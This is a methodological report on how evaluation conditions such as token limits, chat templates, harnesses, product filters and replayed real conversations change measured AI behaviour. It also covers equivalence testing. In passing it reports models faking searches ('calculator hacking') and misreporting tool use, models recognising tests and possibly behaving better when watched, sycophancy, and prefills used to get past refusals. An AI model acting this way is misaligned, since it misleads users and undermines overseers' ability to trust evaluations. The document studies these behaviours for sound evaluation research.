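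McFadyen and colleagues' scoring also means that their curves can never fall. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and on tasks graded right or wrong, an attempt succeeded if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, but their main findings about larger budgets still held.

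Counting any success is reasonable for a study of what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker can often test whether code works. It is less reasonable for a study of what a chat user receives. On HealthBench, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who trusted the last answer would get the worse one.

A fixed budget therefore measures what a model achieves within that budget under a particular scoring rule. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. The tasks that the model would solve with more tokens are mainly the longest ones. In AISI's data, tasks that would take a skilled person longer also take more tokens to solve. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens. When AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview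 on such simulations with 100 million tokens, its performance was still improving at the limit.

The budget can also change how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimates each model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which AISI says takes 12 hours.

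AISI still publishes a trend at 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute does this to keep its results comparable, and that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. That is a good reason to keep a fixed budget in a series that runs over several years, but the resulting horizon is not an estimate of the most the models can do.

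Evaluators who cannot afford the largest token budgets can choose one by its cost per success, which Irregular calculates by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts with no real chance of succeeding. The budget with the lowest cost per success is efficient for the tester, but a well-funded attacker might accept a much higher cost.

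A study of propensity has no reason to look for the token budget that produces the highest rate of the behavior. If the claim is about users, the right limit is the product's, even if it cuts off some replies, because users receive those cut-off replies too.

### Choosing a limit and reporting what it cuts off

A small pilot study can settle most of these questions before the main run.

1. Draw about 100 replies in each condition with the largest limit the model and the money allow. Record the length of each reply and why it ended. Most software for running models reports whether the model produced a stopping token or ran out of room.

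2. Plot the lengths separately for each frame, model and reasoning mode, and mark the replies that show the behaviour. An average can hide a few very long replies. If many replies end exactly at the pilot limit, raise it and run the pilot again.

3. Cut the saved replies at several shorter lengths, such as 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and score them again. This shows how the limit affects the result without any new sampling, because a limit does not change the tokens that come before it. The method fails if the prompt tells the model its budget, as with Seed-OSS, since the model may then pace itself.

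4. Set one limit for all the conditions in a comparison, based on the condition with the longest replies. If none of 100 pilot replies exceeds the limit, the true share could still be about 3 per cent, by the same formula that applies to rare behaviours. For raw continuations, choose a stop rule as well and test it on the pilot replies.

5. In the main study, report the limit, whether it includes hidden reasoning, and the share of replies cut off in each condition. Score the cut-off replies separately as already showing the behaviour, not yet showing it, or unclear, and give the lowest and highest possible rates next to the rate for finished replies.

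To check whether an agent's success rate has levelled off, the researcher can compare its scores at half the token budget and at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points for the final doubling. That is a very strict test for a small benchmark. With 12 problems and five attempts at each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points.

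A researcher who runs the model on their own computers can also finish the cut-off replies. The model's predictions depend only on the tokens so far, so the researcher can put the partial reply back as a prefill and let the model continue with the same sampling settings. A fresh reply to the same prompt will tend to be shorter than the one it replaces, so it is not a substitute. If the study's conclusion changes between the lowest and highest possible rates, the researcher should finish the cut-off replies or raise the limit before paying for more samples.

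## What a deployed chat setting adds

Using the native template, the product's sampling settings and its token limit reproduces only part of the deployed chat setting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. One of the misbehaviours was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in the product was 35.2. They had tested GPT-5.4 on real ChatGPT conversations, and they think most of the error came from differences between the set-up that generated their test replies and the one that runs ChatGPT.

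### The layers of a chat product

A chat product adds text to what the user types, selects which model receives it and checks the model's output. The table lists the main layers and what someone outside the company can do about each.

| Layer | How it can change a result | What an outside researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It sets a role, rules and a reply format for the whole conversation. | Write one, or copy the product's if the developer publishes it. |
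| Earlier turns | The model may stick to a position, a tone or a mistake from earlier on. | Send a whole conversation. The provider decides whether old hidden reasoning can go with it. |
| Memory | Notes from past conversations tell the model about the user. | Add invented notes to the prompt. The product may select and word its notes differently. |
| Tools | Search results, files and program output enter the prompt. The model can also misuse a tool or misreport what it did. | Supply similar tools. Live services and users' files are hard to copy. |
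| Hidden reasoning | The model can work on a problem before replying, and may or may not see that work on later turns. | Use the settings that the programming interface offers. |
| Router | Software picks the model that answers, so the same words can go to different models. | Test each model separately. Only the developer knows how many requests each one receives. |
| Filters | A classifier can block a request or a reply, or pass the request to another model. | Count blocked requests separately. The product may use different filters from the programming interface. |
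| Updates | The developer changes the prompt, the filters or the model, and the product keeps its name. | Use a dated model version where one exists, and record the date of the test. |

The system prompt alone can determine whether a study finds anything, as it did when Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers as Python strings.

Filters can give two products different refusal rates even when they run the same model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Filters also change between versions. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55 per cent fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests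 than Fable 5.1. A drop in refusals between those versions could therefore come from the filter rather than the model's training.

The programming interface for Fable 5.1 at least labels these cases. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a declined request returns "refusal" as the stop reason, along with a category. The customer's software can then automatically send the request to another model. A study should leave that option off or record which model wrote each reply.

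A deployed chat model can change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates of misbehaviour varied between weeks of the same ChatGPT release and between one release and the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during each release may explain part of this, and so may changes in what users asked. A rate measured in one week may therefore not hold for other weeks of the same release. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI similarly notes that it scored older models in their latest versions, so the numbers may differ from those it published at launch.

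### What programming interfaces still allow

Researchers who want raw completion or prefill need a model that accepts it. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its Completions API, the interface for continuing bare text, "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models publicly through it. It named three replacements for its older completion models: babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. None of the three is on OpenAI's November 2026 list of coming shutdowns. That list omits models already shut down, so researchers should check that a model still accepts requests before designing a study around it.

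Anthropic has disabled prefill on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a request that starts the assistant's reply returns an error. Anthropic recommends using system prompt instructions instead. Reasoning is always on, and requests to turn it off or give it a fixed budget also fail. Requests that force the model to call a particular tool, which researchers could otherwise use to get answers in a fixed format, fail too. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also reasons on every request and rejects forced tool calls.

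An instruction is a weak substitute for a prefill because the model may not follow it, especially if the prefill was meant to get past a refusal. The prefills that helped Casademunt and colleagues recover suppressed facts therefore have no exact equivalent on Fable 5.1.

Replaying a conversation on another model also has limits. Earlier Claude models cannot read Fable 5.1's hidden reasoning, although Fable 5.1 can read theirs. Fable 5.1's reasoning also carries over only within the conversation that produced it. A researcher who wants to give Fable 5.1 and an older model the same history, written by Fable 5.1, therefore has to leave the reasoning out.

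Anyone who runs an open model can send it any sequence of tokens, so research on raw frames will rely mostly on open models. Applying the results to a closed product requires assuming that the open and closed models respond to frames in the same way.

Results on closed models can also become impossible to repeat. OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with copies that customers have fine-tuned. After that, nobody will be able to rerun Dubiński and colleagues' tests on the original models through the standard interface. Training new copies is already difficult because OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. On 6 January 2027, it will also stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs.

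### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, is an unusually clear example of how much the settings around a model can matter. One such setting is the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

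In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises conversations that grow too long. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
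| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The benefit of extra reasoning does not transfer either. Going from low to max effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to the maximum. At max effort, the Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

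OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, when it also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the same game from its brief notes and a record of recent moves.

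OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The company has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation. Neither report gives a score with only one of the two settings on, so their separate effects remain unknown.

ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter is the closer match for a claim about users of OpenAI's products, although it copies only part of the product. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one by TNW, compared Astra's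 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can use real conversations instead of inventing users and their histories. Williams and colleagues cut off a ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If the conversations are a representative sample, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

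Real prompts can predict deployed behaviour poorly if the sample is unusual. OpenAI also has a test set of prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. These difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual or extremist material. For the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Across all tracked behaviours that changed this much, the replays were right 84 per cent of the time.

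Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, they had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, though some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, and a forecast that repeats the previous release's rates would capture that too. For GPT-5.4, the replay method was more accurate than this simple forecast on only 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average accuracy was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast, the replay method was more accurate on eight.

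Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies, outside the product, to conversations from its own release, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the product. Because the model and the source of the conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance came from the surrounding software and tools. They then separately measured the effect of using conversations from an older release. The difference in software and tools caused the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

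Williams and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy came mainly from a difference in the sampling software, which they have since fixed. They work at OpenAI and could inspect both systems. Outside researchers who send the same prompts through the API know less about the product and have no good reason to expect a smaller discrepancy.

Tools make a replay harder because giving an unreleased model access to someone's real files or accounts could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and picked the one it thought was real. With the basic simulator, the judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original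 session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so another judge might still detect differences.

Privacy limits which conversations the replays can represent. The ChatGPT sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI publishes only overall rates, so nobody outside the company can check how the grader judged a particular conversation. The sample is also too small to catch the rarest failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

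Researchers without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three newer models. Forecasts based on the replays differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time.

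In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling of the rate. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had two user turns or fewer, and WildChat contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do.

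External researchers' forecasts could be worse than these. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with the same safety software the product uses, which external researchers may not have. They also usually can't see a model's full hidden reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

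If no suitable conversations exist, a researcher can have a model play the user, but the simulated user may differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated customer-service conversations with real ones and found that the simulated ones were much longer, in both words and turns. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so the failure rate per conversation could be too high even if every simulated message were realistic.

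### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and any resulting change in its behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low rate of misbehaviour in testing may not transfer to deployment. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of samples, and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaves better in its tests than in deployment. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

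Replayed conversations reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, and 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

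A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked is easier partly because of the test's format. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

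Some researchers look for evaluation awareness with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They usually train it to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose with a two-by-two set of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One group contained user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, for example with four lettered options. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe labelled as evaluation.

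| Purpose and layout of the prompts | Probe with the usual training | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User request, free-form text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the usual training, the probe detected the layout. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length does not explain the result. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic style without changing their layout had almost no effect.

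The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents the purpose of a prompt. The free-form "tests" were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. A probe that detected tests in general would probably have labelled some prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, two real safety tests, as evaluation, but neither probe labelled any.

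Devbunova varied the question's layout but not the chat template, which can also affect a probe. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger probe signals in larger models across 15 models, after excluding the Qwen family, which did not fit the trend. The researchers also ran gpt-oss-20b with three templates, and the default one gave a much stronger signal than the other two. A weaker signal with an unfamiliar template could mean that the model is less aware of the test, or only that the probe works less well with that template.

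Larger models may also use different clues to tell evaluation from deployment. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to label prompts as one or the other and explain why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. As model size approached 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60 per cent, and roughly 35 per cent of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the request.

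The models gave these explanations when asked, and the explanations may not describe what caused the answers. A second measurement supports the same conclusion, but it covers only two models. In the smaller Phi-3 model, the most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal for "evaluation", compared with about 45 per cent in the larger one. Rewriting the prompts to remove telltale wording changed the models' answers from "evaluation" to "deployment" 48 per cent of the time on average. The study did not measure whether the models then behaved differently.

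Devbunova's result means that a drop in a probe's signal on bare text is poor evidence that the model has stopped recognising the test, because the text may only lack the layout the probe was trained on. A multiple-choice question keeps that layout even without a chat template, so it could still trigger the probe. If Singh and Chaudhary's trend continues in larger models, removing the template and the benchmark layout will not be enough to hide the test from them, because the content can still reveal it.

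Bare text also looks unlike any chat deployment. Neither study compared it with a chat template, so they do not show whether a chat model treats the missing template as a sign of a test. Even if a model shows no awareness of a test when given bare text, it may not be writing as the assistant. To measure how test-like each format appears, a researcher could give a detector the same user requests as bare text, in the chat template alone, and in the template with the product's system prompt and earlier turns. The requests should come from real conversations, so that the detector cannot rely on benchmark layout, and a second judge should record who is speaking in each reply.

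## Testing whether a result carries over to deployed chat

Few researchers can run a study inside a chat product, so most have to judge how far a result from other conditions holds there. That depends on whether they want to use a level, a ranking or an effect, because any of these can transfer to chat when the others don't. A level is a rate or a score, such as refusing 30 per cent of requests. A ranking is the order of several models. An effect is the difference made by a change such as further training or an added sentence in the prompt.

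### Levels, rankings and effects

Suppose further training doubles the rate of a bad behaviour in both raw text and chat, but the behaviour is much rarer in chat.

| | Raw text | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 20% | 4% |
| Rate after training | 40% | 8% |
| Difference | 20 points | 4 points |
| Ratio of the rates | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of the odds | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The ranking of the two versions transfers to chat, but the levels don't, because the chat rates are a fifth of the raw ones. Whether the effect of the training transfers depends on the scale. The ratio between the two versions' rates is the same in both formats, but the training adds 200 bad replies per 1,000 in raw text and only 40 in chat. A company deciding whether to release the model needs to know the increase in chat, while a researcher studying the cause may care more about the ratio. Researchers should decide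 which scale to use in advance, as with the choice between logits and probabilities.

Image recognition has a well-documented case of the same split. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) review the evidence on ImageNet, a test in which software names the object in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models scored 11 to 14 per cent worse but ranked in the same order. When experts allowed several correct labels per image, the gaps between models shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates.

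Paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered most models' scores in a 2025 study but barely changed their ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and on paraphrases of about 53,000 questions. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95 per cent of pairs kept their order.

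*Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six models in 63 per cent of cases. This conflicts less with the finding above than it seems to, because six models form 15 pairs and the ranking changes if any pair swaps. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of swapping, 54 per cent of rankings would change. Some prompt changes had larger effects. Padding the prompt with quotation marks and line breaks reduced the rank correlation to about 0.65.

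A frame changes the order of two models only when its effects on their scores differ by more than the gap between them. Lunardi and colleagues tested models whose average scores ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, so most of the gaps were wide. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, changing the prompt typically moved a model's score by about 14 per cent of the spread between the best and worst of 15 models. Models in the middle of the table, where scores were close, still moved several places.

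### Screening résumés with and without the template

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured all three kinds of transfer on one set of items, although their aim was to test whether a model that screens job applicants is swayed by how a résumé is presented. They invented 102 candidates, with two strong, two borderline and two weak for each of 17 occupations. They wrote every candidate's résumé in five styles: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kind of damage that document-conversion software causes. An automatic check for changed facts rejected five of the 510 résumés.

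The models scored each résumé separately against the requirements of the job. Software then compared the scores of two candidates at a time, which gave two measures:

validity = share of pairs in which the stronger candidate has the higher score

flip rate = share of comparisons in which a new style changes the decision

A decision can favour either candidate or be a tie. Ties count as misses in the validity score, and a change from a tie to a preference counts as a flip. A flip is not necessarily an error, since the new decision may be right. Chen and Xiao ran three chat models on raw prompts and in their native templates.

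| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity on raw prompts | 0.622 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| Validity in the template | 0.781 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| Flip rate on raw prompts | 0.357 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Flip rate in the template | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.456 |

The validity levels did not transfer. Validity was 16 to 29 points higher with the chat template than with raw completion, so the raw scores greatly understated how well these models can distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

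The rankings only partly transferred. Llama-3.1 had the highest validity in both formats, but the other two models swapped places. That swap could be due to chance, because their 95 per cent intervals in the template, 0.49 to 0.61 and 0.51 to 0.64, largely overlap. The difference between formats is clearer in the flip rates. On raw prompts, the three models were within six flips per 1,000 comparisons of each other, so a researcher would have judged them equally unstable. In the template, Gemma flipped about 1.5 times as often as either Llama.

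The broad effect transferred. A change of style altered at least 28 per cent of decisions for every model in both formats, so the missing template cannot fully explain the instability. The size of the effect changed with the format, and the direction of that change depended on the model. Adding the template lowered the flip rate for both Llamas and raised it for Gemma.

Ties may explain part of the rise in Gemma's flips. Random scores without ties would give a validity of about 0.5, but Gemma's raw validity was 0.287. Unless it scored the weaker candidates higher more often than not, at least 43 per cent of the raw pairs must have been ties. In the template, the stronger candidate won 57.6 per cent of pairs, so at most 42 per cent could have been ties. A model that gives every candidate the same score has no ranking to reverse, so Gemma may have flipped more because it had begun to distinguish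 between candidates. The published tables don't separate ties from reversals.

Chen and Xiao do not report how often a decision changes when a model scores the same résumé twice, so it is unclear how much of the flip rate is sampling noise. It would also help to report flips separately for pairs of equally qualified candidates, about a fifth of the total by their counts, because no decision is right for those pairs and a flip matters less.

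The study's main table ranks some models by raw results and others by template results. Llama-3.1 leads the table with its template score. Mistral-7B had the highest raw validity, at 0.644, but has no template result, so the data don't show whether it would have scored higher than Llama-3.1 with its own template. Chen and Xiao treat their intervals as pilot-scale evidence because they are based on only 17 occupations, and they suggest testing real résumés and complete hiring systems next.

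### From raw text to the product, one change at a time

Comparing two formats shows whether a result changes between them. To find out why, a researcher can run the same items under a series of conditions, starting with the original study's setup and changing one thing at a time until the setup is as close to the product as possible.

| Condition | What changes | What a large shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
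| Raw text | Nothing: the original prompt and settings | |
| Plain dialogue | Labels for the user and the assistant | The result depends on who is speaking. |
| Native template | The model's special tokens replace the labels | Chat training tied the behaviour to those tokens. |
| Product sampling | Temperature and top-p | The behaviour begins with tokens whose probability the settings alter. |
| Product token budget | The limit on length | Replies were cut off, or had more room than users' replies do. |
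| System prompt | The product's instructions, or the closest available | The instructions encourage or suppress the behaviour. |
| History and tools | Earlier turns, search results and files | The behaviour depends on the course of a conversation. |

An unfinished sentence may have to be reworded as a question before it makes sense as a user's message. The researcher should then run the question as raw text too, because otherwise the measured effect of the template will include the effect of the rewording. Format caused a similar confusion in Devbunova's work on evaluation awareness, where a probe that seemed to detect tests turned out to detect their layout.

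Testing over more than one turn can matter as much as using the right template. In the sycophancy study, Yao and colleagues put the sentence "I think the answer is X" either before the question or in a second message, after the model had answered. On questions they knew, chat models adopted the wrong suggestion 12 to 52 per cent of the time when it came before the question, and 61 to 100 per cent of the time when it came after their answer. A single-turn test would have missed most of this sycophancy, even with the right template.

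If Lₖ is the level in condition k, the steps add up to the total difference:

L₇ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + … + (L₇ − L₆)

The share of the total effect attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, because they interact. For example, a system prompt may have little effect in raw text but a large one inside the chat template. Testing every combination of six changes would take 64 conditions instead of seven. A smaller test adds one condition, which is the final setup without the change that seems to matter most. To support a claim about training, a study needs to run both the base and the chat model in every condition, as in the two-by-two design.

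The researcher should run the two ends of the chain first, since comparing them shows whether the result transfers. The conditions between them are worth running only if the results at the two ends differ or the study is about the cause. With a closed model, it is best to send requests for all conditions in mixed order over the same days, so that an update by the provider isn't mistaken for the effect of a step.

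### Scoring without knowing the condition

The scoring rule can change a model's measured accuracy even when its replies stay the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies to school mathematics problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. A researcher who used one rule for raw text and another for chat could easily mistake such a change for a frame effect.

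The same scorer should judge every condition with the same instructions, because their wording can change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five wordings of a judge model's instructions. The ranking of the four models being tested changed in 43.3 per cent of comparisons between wordings on factual questions, but never on open-ended dialogue.

Replacing the judge changes the scores more than the rankings. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, three judges scored 1,602 runs and ranked them in nearly the same order. But two of the judges gave two of the nine models an average score above 8, while the third gave no model an average that high. Researchers who claim that a model reaches an absolute standard in chat need to check that claim against human experts, even if several automatic judges agree on the order.

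Scorers should also not know which condition a reply came from. The researcher can apply the stop rule, remove role markers, shuffle the replies from all conditions and give each a random code. Some raw continuations may still be recognisable because they read like part of a novel. A person should label a sample from each condition so that the study can report the judge's error rate for each. If the judge misses 5 per cent of cases in chat and 30 per cent in raw text, the frame will appear to have an effect even when the behaviour is equally common in both.

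Before comparing rates, the scorer also has to check that the score measures the same behaviour in both conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to) from external validity (whether its findings hold in other settings). If 30 per cent of raw continuations contain threats by fictional narrators and 30 per cent of chat replies contain threats by the assistant, the equal rates describe different behaviours.

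### Uncertainty by prompt

Since replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, the simplest approach is to calculate the rate for each prompt in both conditions and take the difference. If dᵢ is the difference for prompt i, and there are m prompts, then

average difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

standard error = standard deviation of the dᵢ / √m

If the differences have a standard deviation of 17 points, the standard error is 1.2 points with 200 prompts and 3.0 with 32. When prompts come in families, such as one question asked about many professions, the sample size is the number of families. Chen and Xiao resampled whole occupations for this reason.

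The calculation works only if the records link each reply to its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results of 5,000 problems in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it had to test for equivalence with the averages of just three runs.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two conditions were identical. A small study will often find no significant difference even when the true difference is large, because it has too little data to detect it. To show that two conditions are practically the same, the researcher has to start by assuming that they differ enough to matter, then test whether the data reject that assumption. This requires choosing an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference the researcher considers too small to matter.

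The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. Both must be significant at the 5 per cent level. This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely within the margins.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the behaviour is 2 points more common in chat than in raw text. The table compares the studies with 200 and 32 prompts.

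| | 200 prompts | 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| p-value of the ordinary test | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% interval (difference ± 1.645 standard errors) | 0.0 to 4.0 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| Inside −5 to +5? | Yes | No |

Neither study finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports equivalence. The smaller one is inconclusive because its data are consistent with a chat rate 3 points lower or almost 7 points higher. Its higher p-value is not better evidence that the rates are the same.

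A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) used an equivalence test to check whether each of 12 models scored within 10 points on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles. All 12 passed, although ordinary tests detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

Claims that two things perform equally well rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its parameters with less precision to save memory, performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin that was set beforehand.

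### Choosing the margin and the number of prompts

The equivalence margin should depend on how the result will be used. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar scores were equivalent, because the gap between them and a separate group of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. If the margin is too wide, passing the test can be uninformative. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the 5-point margin was as large as the effect that a rival explanation predicted, so passing the test did not rule out that explanation.

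The number of prompts depends on how close the true difference is to the margin. With the same standard deviation of 17 points and a margin of 5, these numbers give an 80 per cent chance of passing:

| True difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | About 100 |
| 2 points | About 200 |
| 4 points | About 1,800 |

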